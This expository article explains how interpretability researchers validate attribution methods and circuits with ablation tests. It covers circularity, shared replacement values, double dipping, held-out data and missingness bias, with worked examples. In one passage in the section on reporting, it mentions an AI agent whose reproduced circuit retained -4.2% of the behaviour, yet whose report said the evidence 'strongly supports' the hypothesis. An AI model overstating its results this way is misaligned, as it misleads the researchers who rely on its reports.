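# Circular validation in interpretability: when ablation tests confirm the method that chose what to ablate

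## What ablation tests are meant to show

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. The network does a long series of simple arithmetic operations using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Nobody can tell from reading the weights why the network labeled a given photograph "car", so much of the field works on the smaller question of which parts of the input or network mattered for that output. An *attribution method* scores how much each part contributed. Researchers usually check these scores with *ablation*, which means replacing a part's value with another (zero, an average, noise, or its value on a different input) to remove its information, then seeing how the output changes.

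### Scores for pixels, words and components

An attribution method outputs a heatmap with one number per pixel for an image classifier, or one number per token (a word or piece of a word) for a text model. Researchers also score a model's internal parts. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, these are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the connections through which one component passes its output to the next.

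Gradient-based methods get their scores from slopes. The simplest version, which Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, computes how steeply the class score changes when a pixel's colour changes slightly, and takes the size of that slope as the pixel's importance. This takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network yields the slopes for all pixels at once. Samek and colleagues point out that, for the class "car", the slope indicates what change would make the image more or less like a car, rather than what in the image is evidence of a car.

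Other methods remove one part at a time and record how far the output falls. Take a toy model f = x1² + x2 at the input x1 = 3, x2 = 1, where the output is 10. The slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are 6 and 1. Setting x1 to zero drops the output from 10 to 1, and setting x2 to zero drops it to 9, so the removal scores are 9 and 1. The slopes and removal scores rank the inputs in the same order here but differ in size. In a real network, the order can differ too.

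Both families exist for connections inside a model, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, explain. Edge activation patching overwrites the signal on one connection with the signal from a contrasting input and measures the change in the output, which costs one run of the model per connection. Edge attribution patching estimates all those changes from a single backward pass:

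score(i → j) = (a_i − ã_i) · ∂z/∂h_j

Here a_i is component i's output on the original input, ã_i is its output on the contrasting input, h_j is the input to component j, and z is the model's output. The formula multiplies the difference between a_i and ã_i by the slope.

### Why removal became the standard test

When two attribution methods produce different heatmaps for the same photograph, researchers can't check them against a list of the pixels the network really used, because no such list exists. The heatmaps are needed for the same reason. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies this lack of ground truth as the basic obstacle to evaluation.

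Human judgement is the obvious substitute, but it doesn't measure what the model relied on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a correct heatmap highlights the road, but a score based on overlap with a hand-drawn box around the car counts that as a mistake. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of text datasets on which people marked the supporting passages, distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which people agree with, from a *faithful* one, which picks out what the model relied on. On movie reviews, their tests of the two properties ranked methods differently. Scores taken from the model's attention weights matched the human markings better than scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of the input (0.417 against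 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But when DeYoung and colleagues removed the top-scored words, the model's confidence fell more for LIME's words than for attention's (0.187 against 0.129 on average). This test may favour LIME, because LIME also perturbs the input to get its scores.

Removal appealed because it checks a heatmap against the network's own output. If the highlighted region caused the decision, removing it should change the decision. Samek and colleagues, who believed they were the first to raise the question of objective heatmap quality, ranked small square regions of each image by heatmap score. They overwrote the regions with random pixel values, starting from the top of the ranking, and tracked the class score over the first 100 regions, about 16% of the image. Over 5,040 images from each of three datasets, the score fell most steeply with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method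 that passes the output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Slope-based heatmaps did worse than a random ordering on one of the datasets. The test needed no human annotators, and it could show that a method performed badly, which a display of attractive heatmaps cannot do.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A *necessity test* ablates the parts that the method scored as important and checks whether the behaviour disappears. A *sufficiency test* ablates all the other parts and checks whether the behaviour remains.

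Ablation tests on images usually produce curves. Petsiuk and colleagues define a *deletion curve*, the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed in order of importance, and an *insertion curve*, the same probability as pixels are added in that order to a blurred copy of the image. They summarise each curve by the area under it. A good ranking gives a small deletion area, because the probability drops sharply early on, and a large insertion area.

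A deletion curve is easy to compute by hand for f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, where every feature starts at 1 and is set to 0 when deleted.

- Removing the features in the order a, b, c gives the outputs 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.
- To get the area, average each neighbouring pair (0.75, 0.35, 0.10), add the averages, and divide by the three steps: 0.40.
- The reverse order c, b, a gives 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, with an area of 0.60.

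No ranking of this model's features can have a deletion area below 0.40, so that score means little until it is compared with the score of another ranking for the same model. The insertion area for the order a, b, c is 0.60, which is 1 minus the deletion area. In a model that only adds up its features, the insertion curve adds no information to the deletion curve.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues use two differences. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the input x, and r for the words that the explanation selects:

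comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the words hurt the prediction. The name "sufficiency" confuses many readers because a *low* score is good, meaning that the words alone nearly reproduced the prediction. When a method scores every word but doesn't select any, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. These measures are still in common use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to language models with some attention layers removed, using the top 10% to 50% of tokens. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) lists insertion and deletion among the most popular metrics in the field, but shows that the choice of replacement value can change how the methods rank.

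Researchers usually use ablation to test a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Everything outside the circuit is the *complement*. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averages 3.56 in the full model. When they ablated the complement, the circuit kept 87% of this difference.

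Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the current form of the measures. Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, m(C) the value with the complement ablated, m(C̄) the value with the circuit ablated, and m(∅) the value with everything ablated:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

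Faithfulness here tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness tests whether the circuit is necessary, so its ideal value is 0, meaning that none of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a simpler ratio of probabilities and reports a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2 for a circuit of 11 neurons behind the word "eat". This means that the 11 neurons alone give the word 95% of its usual probability, and the model without them still gives it 20%. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads performs the task better alone than the intact model does, presumably because the ablation also removed components that worked against the answer.

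### Why neither test implies the other

Consider a model with a spare part:

f = max(x1, x2) + 0.5·x3, at x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, with zero as the replacement value.

The output is 1.5. Removing either x1 or x2 alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the maximum. Removing both lowers the output by 1, and removing x3 lowers it by 0.5. A method that removes one feature at a time therefore ranks x3 first and gives x1 and x2 a score of zero, although together they account for two thirds of the output.

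Now suppose an explanation selects x1 and x3. Keeping only these gives 1.5, the full output, so the sufficiency test is a perfect pass. Removing them leaves 1.0, because x2 takes over, so the necessity test shows a loss of only a third. The curves disagree as well:

| Order of features | Outputs under deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs under insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
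|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 | 1.5, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.92 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.92 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.92 | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.92 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0 | 1.08 | 0, 1.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.08 |

The order x1, x3, x2 is the best of the three on insertion and the worst on deletion. Insertion favours a ranking when adding its top features quickly completes one working set, while deletion favours a ranking when removing them quickly breaks every working set. Such reversals also occur between published measures, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses them to argue that the choice of measure is not neutral.

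Real networks contain components that can take over when others are removed. Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and expected the behaviour to break. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name instead. Wang and colleagues then proposed a stricter criterion, also called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. Random subsets produced small gaps between the two, but a search for subsets with large gaps found one of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, in a circuit that had done well on sufficiency.

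Edin and colleagues found a smaller-scale version inside single attention heads. A head divides a fixed total of attention among positions in the text. If two positions hold the same information and each gets half the attention, ablating the score of one shifts its share to the other, and the output doesn't change. They compare this to a firing squad of two soldiers, where the prisoner still dies if either one is stopped from shooting, so neither appears responsible. By their count, this happens between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

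The opposite failure occurs when parts work only together. With f = min(x1, x2) at x1 = x2 = 1, removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe both patterns as logic gates, OR when any one part is enough and AND when all are needed, and recommend choosing the direction of the experiment with the gate in mind. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something close to the AND pattern in four language models. Ablating the 20 top-ranked connections pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four, but the circuits that could sustain the behaviour alone were often large.

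Because models can have redundant components, passing an ablation test also does not show that a circuit is the only one that can do the task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections did the same job.

### Who chooses the parts

Every test described so far needs a list of parts to remove or keep, and the list usually comes from the method being tested. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes the standard pipeline, in which the attribution ranks the features and the evaluator then removes features according to that ranking and queries the model. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, for instance, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) evaluate their method DeepSHAP by hiding features according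 to the attribution values. Arora and colleagues build a circuit from the components with the highest attribution scores and ablate the others. This is reasonable in itself, since a ranking has to be tested on the parts it ranks. It becomes a problem when the method got its scores by making much the same removals and measuring much the same output, because a large drop then partly repeats the measurement that put those parts at the top of the list.

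## Find out what the method and its test have in common

An attribution method and the ablation test that checks it can share three things:

- *The measured quantity.* The method scores parts by removing them and recording how the output changes, and the test does the same.
- *The replacement value.* Both put the same thing, such as zero or an average, in place of what they remove.
- *The data.* The test runs on the same prompts or images that the researcher used to choose the parts.

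*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) uses the term "validation circularity" for cases where researchers validate a circuit with the same ablation experiments they used to find it. Such a test shares all three with the method. New prompts fix only the shared data, so each kind of sharing is worth checking separately.

### A shared quantity

Researchers call the method that removes one feature at a time *occlusion*, or leave-one-out. Its score for feature i is:

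s_i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Occlusion's top-ranked feature is, by definition, the one whose removal lowers the output most, so no other ranking can produce a lower value at the first step of a deletion curve. This holds for any model f, including an untrained network with random weights, which has no learned behaviour to explain.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that occlusion gets the best possible score on two published measures for text models. One checks whether removing the top-ranked word flips the predicted class. With more than two classes, the best score isn't quite guaranteed, because the removal that lowers the predicted class most may not be the one that lets another class overtake it. The other measure removes each word on its own and computes the rank correlation between the resulting output changes and the method's scores.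 Occlusion's scores are those output changes, so the correlation is 1 whatever the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes a similar test called Single Deletion, which checks whether each feature's score is proportional to the change that its removal causes, and so compares occlusion's scores with themselves.

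If the model is additive, occlusion wins the rest of the curve too. An additive model has the form

f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + … + g_n(x_n)

so removing several features lowers the output by the sum of their separate scores. The lowest possible output after k removals comes from removing the k features with the highest scores, and this is the order that occlusion gives. For the earlier model f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, occlusion gives the order a, b, c, which has the lowest possible area of 0.40.

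Real networks aren't additive, but the guaranteed win at the first step still matters. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which proposes an attribution method for images, points out that most of a deletion score comes from the first few removals.

Occlusion can fail the test because features interact. After the first step, the test removes sets of features that occlusion never removed together, and when features interact, the effect of removing a set can differ from the sum of the separate effects. Suppose the earlier model with a spare part gives x3 less weight, so that f = max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3. Occlusion again ranks x3 first, and its curve runs 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0, with an area of 0.87. The order x1, x2, x3 does worse at the first step, where occlusion is certain to do best, but its curve runs 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0, with an area of only 0.67, so occlusion loses the test.

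Zhou and Shah illustrate this in text with the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective leaves the other two to carry the sentiment. They also measured its practical effect, using a sentiment classifier and film-review sentences averaging 19 words. On comprehensiveness (higher is better), averaged over every step from the full sentence to an empty one, occlusion scored 0.509, LIME 0.682 and a random ranking 0.218. SHAP, which averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, scored 0.612.

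So a removal-based method can score far below other methods on a removal-based test. But in these results, what a method shares with the test still seems to matter. LIME and SHAP get their scores from copies of the sentence with several words missing, so unlike occlusion, they have already sampled the kind of removal that the test makes in its later steps. A search that optimised the test score itself did better than all of them, at 0.740.

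The same reasoning applies inside a model. If a researcher ablates every attention head in turn, picks the one with the largest effect, and then reports that ablating this head damages the behaviour, the report repeats a measurement the researcher already has. Ablating the top ten heads together is a new measurement, and its result can be very different from the sum of the ten separate effects. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that other heads took over when they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once.

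### A shared replacement value

Even in an additive model, a ranking is only sure to win if the test removes features in the same way as the method did. Take

f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3, at (1, 1, 1)

where the output is 6. If the replacement values are (0, 0, 0), the removal scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the ranking is x1, x2, x3. If the replacement values are (1, 0, 0), then replacing x1 leaves it at 1, so its score is zero. The scores are 0, 2 and 1, and the ranking is x2, x3, x1. Each ranking can then go through a deletion test with either set of replacement values:

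| Ranking | Test with (0, 0, 0) | Test with (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3, from removal with (0, 0, 0) | 6, 3, 1, 0 (area 2.33) | 6, 6, 4, 3 (area 4.83) |
| x2, x3, x1, from removal with (1, 0, 0) | 6, 4, 3, 0 (area 3.33) | 6, 4, 3, 3 (area 3.83) |

Lower areas are better, so each ranking wins the test that uses its own replacement values and loses the other one. Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions. Suppose x1 equals 1 on almost every input. Replacing features with their typical values will then show that x1 makes no difference, while replacing them with zero will show that it supplies half of the output. A researcher can't use a deletion test to decide which question to ask.

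*Back to the Baseline* proves a general version of this for linear models, where f is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by w_i·x_i, the feature's weight times its value. Occlusion computes this number, and so does multiplying each slope by the feature's value, so both get the best possible deletion score. Integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path to the input, and RISE, which averages the output over randomly masked copies, also get the best possible score. If the test adds random noise to the features instead, the size of the change depends on w_i but not x_i. The optimal methods are then the plain slope and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. *Back to the Baseline* also reports deletion scores for more than 15 methods on one image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. The ranking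 of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted features.

An experiment by Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, shows how easily a researcher could exploit this. They compared three methods on a sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that the language model BERT considers likely in that position. HEDGE scores a group of words by covering the rest of the sentence with a padding symbol. Ju and colleagues then ran each method through tests that removed words in different ways:

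| Method | Delete important words: drop in probability | Replace important words using BERT: drop in probability | Pad unimportant words: probability that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.984 |

Higher is better in every column, and each method comes first in the column that resembles it, though Marg's lead is narrow. HEDGE's rise from last to first has two possible causes, because the padding test also removes unimportant words instead of important ones. The two drop columns are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in what replaces the removed words, and the winner still changes between them.

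Zhou and Shah make the same point in general terms. For any evaluation measure, someone can define an explanation method that does best on it, and for any explanation method, someone can define a measure that ranks it first, such as closeness to that method's own output. A method can therefore always win on some test that matches it, and the win is weak evidence for the method unless it also does well with replacement values it didn't use.

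### Shared data and double dipping

Statisticians use the term *double dipping* for using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. In their review *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) trace concern about the practice back at least to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949. They also quote Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

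Circular analysis became a public issue in neuroscience in 2009, when Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues published *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. Brain scanners record activity in around 100,000 small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers usually pick out a group of voxels to study further. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 brain-scanning papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis used the same data to select voxels and to test them, in a way that could bias the result. They did not conclude that these papers were wrong, since the bias may often have been small and the main claim may have rested on other evidence.

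Kriegeskorte and colleagues also showed how large the bias can get. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two judgment tasks. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions, and only then split the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified the task from brain activity with over 90% accuracy on the test half. It did equally well when they replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they selected voxels using the training half alone, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, still well above chance. The original analysis had produced both a real finding and a spurious one, and its results could not have shown which was which.

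The same thing can happen with attention heads. Suppose a researcher ablates 100 heads one at a time and measures the effect of each, when none of them actually affects the task. The measurements will still be noisy, because each is averaged over a limited number of prompts. Suppose this noise is independent for each head and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The ten largest measured effects will then average about 1.7. For ten heads chosen beforehand, the average would have a standard deviation of 1/√10, or about 0.32. A researcher who ignores the selection will therefore see an effect more than five standard errors above zero. On new prompts, the noise is independent of the selection, so the expected average for the same ten heads is zero.

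Real effects reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the true effects vary from head to head as much as the noise does, about half of the top heads' apparent lead over the average head will disappear on new prompts. More prompts help, because using four times as many halves the noise. Neufeld and colleagues ran simulations in which an analyst picks the candidate with the largest measured effect and puts a standard 90% confidence interval around it. The interval contained the true value 88.8% of the time with strong real effects, 77.9% with medium ones, and less than 1% with none. Double dipping is therefore most dangerous when effects are small, which is also when researchers most need a test.

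Choosing prompts can cause the same bias as choosing heads. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for reviewers, describes researchers who find no overall change in a set of neurons, then group the neurons by their initial activity. The quiet neurons appear to speed up and the active ones to slow down, a pattern that noise alone would produce. An interpretability researcher makes this mistake by picking the prompts where ablating a head did the most damage, then reporting the head's effect on those prompts.

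A second team that repeats the whole search may not expose the error. In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) considers an analyst who tries 2,981 analyses of an effect whose true size is zero and reports the largest result. With 100 observations per analysis, the estimate from a single analysis chosen in advance would have a standard deviation of 0.100. The reported maximum averages 0.354 and varies by only about 0.033 from study to study. Two teams would therefore report nearly the same effect, even though the chance that they picked the same analysis is 1 in 2,981. In interpretability, a similar effect size in a second search is likewise weak evidence, and finding the same heads again is stronger evidence.

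### Held-out data, corrections and fixed designs

The standard remedy is to split the prompts before measuring anything, choose the heads on one part, and test them on the other. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, did this with the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the task of continuing a repeated sequence of four words. Huang used 100 prompts to choose five heads and another 100 to test them. On the held-out prompts, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The ranking of all 144 heads was also almost identical in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974), which suggests that noise had little influence on the choice. However, Huang made only one random split and did not check whether others would select the same five heads.

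The two parts must be independent. If near-copies of the same prompt appear in both, some of the noise carries over. *PatternMiner* (2026), in which AI agents study small models trained on mathematical problems, avoids this by keeping each group of related examples within one part. Two agents each chose a set of four attention heads using 320 pairs of examples from 29 groups. In the final comparison, which used 249 pairs from 22 other groups, their sets ranked first and second among 19 candidates. When data are scarce, researchers can rotate the held-out part and average the results (cross-validation). Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that researchers must then redo the selection from scratch in each round.

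A *correction for many comparisons* lets researchers test every head on all the data by requiring stronger evidence for each one. With 100 heads that do nothing and the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance, and the probability of at least one false alarm is over 99% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.05% in this example, which keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%.

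Correcting the test that selects a region doesn't make it safe to reuse the same data afterwards. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They found the region by comparing A with D, using a properly corrected test, then compared A with B inside it on the same data. The second comparison should have been significant at the 5% level in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it was significant in 20. The region was real, but its exact borders tended to include voxels where noise had raised the response to A.

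Neufeld and colleagues describe another limit. They simulated a set of candidates of which only one had a real effect. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the apparent winner contained the true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when a candidate with no effect had won by luck. Held-out data don't have this weakness, but they leave fewer prompts for each stage. Selective inference, the subject of their review, also includes methods that use all the data and calculate how far the selection should have shifted the result.

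A researcher who looks at the result on held-out prompts, changes the method and tests again on the same prompts is now selecting on the held-out data too. This is why some researchers fix the whole design in advance. Eftekharizadeh (2026) did so in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether a language model explaining its answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. Each prompt contained a sentence in which an expert recommended a wrong option, which raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh used one part of the prompts to develop the measurements, a second to settle the remaining choices, and a third for the test, which was analyzed only once. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the rules for passing before anyone saw the test data. One rule required that a control direction in the model's activations, with no information about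 the expert's recommendation, reproduce less than half of the measured effect.

Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer for the intervention by how accurately the recommendation could be read from it. Choosing the layer where the intervention worked best and then reporting that it works there would have been double dipping. In the most impressive case, the control reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the result failed. A fourth model passed on one measure. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass along with two other possible explanations for it, and did not change the rule.

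Many interpretability projects don't report enough for a reader to judge whether noise could explain their results. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads and runs the code behind research projects, and tested it on 30 interpretability projects. It failed 24 of them on statistical significance because their main results lacked adequate error bars, confidence intervals or tests. Those findings may still be true, and the sample is unusual. AI agents produced 20 of the projects, all of which failed, while six of the ten human-written ones passed. One agent tried to reproduce the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Its circuit retained −4.2% of the original behaviour, so the preference between the two names had slightly reversed, yet the agent concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

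### What fresh data cannot cure

Testing on new prompts guards against chance results in the original sample, but not against errors that occur on every prompt, such as those caused by a shared quantity or replacement value. A method that scores each input separately, as occlusion does, produces a new ranking for every new input, and that ranking again scores best on the first deletion step. If setting a head to zero disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the head's function, it will do so on the held-out prompts too. Huang lists this possibility as a limitation of the GPT-2 study, which used only zeros.

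Errors caused by faulty code also recur on new prompts. GPT-2 joins the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang found existing code that tried to ablate a head by zeroing a slice of the result *after* the mixing, which removes a little of every head's contribution. The effects measured with this code had almost no correlation (0.057) with those from a correct ablation, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A test on held-out prompts would have used the same faulty code, so the wrong heads would presumably have passed.

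More data of the same kind can't settle some questions of interpretation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists some of them. A change in the output after an intervention may have travelled along a path that is normally inactive. If an ablation has no effect, the information may be spread over many components rather than absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known demonstration in which a brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show activity because the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons. A correction was enough to fix that error, but the paper argues that interpretability has a deeper problem, because the record of a network's computation often fits more than one explanation.

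### Whether such tests are circular at all

Some critics object to testing any ranking by removing what it ranks highly. Ju and colleagues argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method, because it assigns an importance to the group of words it removes. When the group contains one word, the test is the same as leave-one-out. In their view, a good score shows that two attribution methods agree, not that either is faithful. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, a study of heart scans, write that such tests "presume the ranking is meaningful in order to evaluate it". *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) identifies a further assumption, that there is a unique set of important features whose removal would lower accuracy, but models with redundant parts violate this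 assumption.

The reply is that the ranking is a hypothesis that removing certain features will lower the output faster than removing others. Testing it requires using the ranking to choose which features to remove. The prediction must be able to turn out wrong, and it often does. Slope-based heatmaps did worse than a random order on one of Samek and colleagues' datasets, other gradient methods have done worse than random rankings when researchers retrained the model after removal, and occlusion did worse than LIME in Zhou and Shah's experiment.

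This reply seems right for methods that compute their scores without removing anything. A slope measures how the output responds to a tiny change, so finding that the ranking also predicts the effect of deleting whole regions is a real discovery. The reply fails for occlusion at the first step of the curve, where the prediction can't be wrong. Circularity therefore depends on both the method and the test, and the same deletion curve can be strong evidence for one heatmap and weak evidence for another.

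Ju and colleagues recommend against using removal tests to compare methods at all, because nobody can show that one way of removing words is the faithful one. This goes further than their results require, since scoring best under several replacement values, including ones that favour rival methods, is some evidence for a method. Their concern still applies to rankings based on a single replacement value, which may mainly reflect how closely each method resembles the test. Zhou and Shah instead accept the close link between methods and measures. They argue that if a measure really captures what people want from an explanation, researchers should optimise it directly and then judge the resulting explanations by whether they help people with a practical task.

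Someone running or reading a single test can more usefully ask whether a wrong explanation could have failed it. One way to find out is to put something known to be wrong through the same procedure. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did this with random numbers and got an accuracy above 90%, which showed that the procedure was broken. Running occlusion on an untrained network would test the first step of a deletion curve in the same way.

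The answer depends on the claim as well as on the test. Huang's result could support the claim that the five heads affect the copying task, because heads chosen through lucky noise would have failed on the held-out prompts. It could not establish the stronger claim that the heads are specialised for copying, because heads that matter for every task would have passed just as easily. To test the stronger claim, Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to simple arithmetic. The difference was somewhat larger for the chosen heads than for randomly chosen ones (p = 0.078). In a larger run, planned in advance, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.274), and Huang kept only the first claim.

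## Choose what replaces the removed part

Huang ablated attention heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can itself disrupt the network. An ablation should remove a part's information and change nothing else, but later layers still process whatever value replaces the part's output.

Suppose a network's output is

y = s − 2·max(0, 3 − a)

where s is the evidence for the answer and a is an internal component whose value lies between 4 and 6 on every real input. On real inputs, 3 − a is negative, so a never affects the output, and if s is 4, y is 4 too. Setting a to zero lowers y to −2, so a necessity test would find that a is essential. Setting a to 5, its average, leaves y at 4. Both replacements delete everything that a could reveal about the input, so the drop of 6 comes entirely from giving the network a value it never normally receives.

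Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information *deletion* and the harm done by the replacement value *spoofing*. The replacement can make the network process the input as if it were a different one. It can also contradict what other components carry, which puts later layers into states that never occurred in training. Researchers run necessity tests to measure deletion, but the drop in performance includes both effects.

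### What each replacement deletes and keeps

| Replacement | What it deletes | What it keeps | When it is unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, or black pixels | The whole value | Nothing | When real values are rarely near zero |
| Mean over a dataset | Differences between inputs | The part's average contribution | When real values cluster away from their mean |
| Added noise | Some of the signal | A noisy copy of the original value | When the noise is large |
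| Blur | Fine detail | Colours and rough shapes | Less often than a flat colour |
| Infilling by a generative model | Whatever the surroundings don't predict | Whatever they do predict | When the infilling model adds artefacts |
| Value from a random other input | Information about this input | The part's normal range and variation | When it conflicts with the rest of the network |
| Value from a closely matched input | Only what differs between the two inputs | Everything they share | Rarely, if the match is close |

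Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement doesn't depend on the input, as with zeros, means and values from random inputs. The other replacements in the table are partial by this definition because they can keep some information about the input, which can hide the removed part's importance. For example, if a generative model fills in a dog's missing snout from the rest of the dog, the new picture also has a snout, so a classifier that relies on snouts may give almost the same output.

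Total ablations carry the opposite risk of overstating the part's importance, because they are more likely to give the network unusual activations. Their advantage is that they delete everything specific to the input.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

This inflation can be large in image classifiers. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture and can't accept one with a hole in it, so evaluators paint over the region they want to remove. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term *missingness bias* for the errors this causes.

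Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared two models. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million weights, they painted the patches black. ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million weights, cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a list of tokens, so the researchers could drop the removed patches from the list.

Blacking out a random half of each picture shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was gone, its new predictions had little to do with the contents. ViT-S kept most of its original predictions. When a prediction changed, the new class was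 usually related to the original, such as sea slug for a flatworm.

Jain and colleagues then ran a necessity test on heatmaps from LIME. They removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed, using four rankings for each network:

- the network's own LIME ranking;
- the LIME ranking of a network with the same design but a different random starting point;
- the LIME ranking of the other type of network;
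- a random ranking.

On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate. A researcher who tested only the network's own heatmap would have seen the predictions change quickly and concluded that the heatmap was good, although removing random patches changed them about as quickly. On ViT-S, the network's own ranking did best, its twin's ranking came second, and the other two had little effect. LIME also removes patches to get its scores, so it used the same replacement as the test on both networks. Despite this advantage, it did no better than random on ResNet-50.

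The fill colour also made LIME's own output unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, and for ResNet-50 the top-ranked patches agreed between colours hardly more than randomly selected patches would.

Other fills didn't solve the problem. The dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blurring caused less bias but also removed less information, since people could still roughly recognise a fully blurred picture. ViT-S was less biased than ResNet-50 even with blacked-out patches, and dropping the patches worked better still, so the difference between the two networks came partly from their design and partly from the replacement. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with missing patches also helped, but it meant testing a different network.

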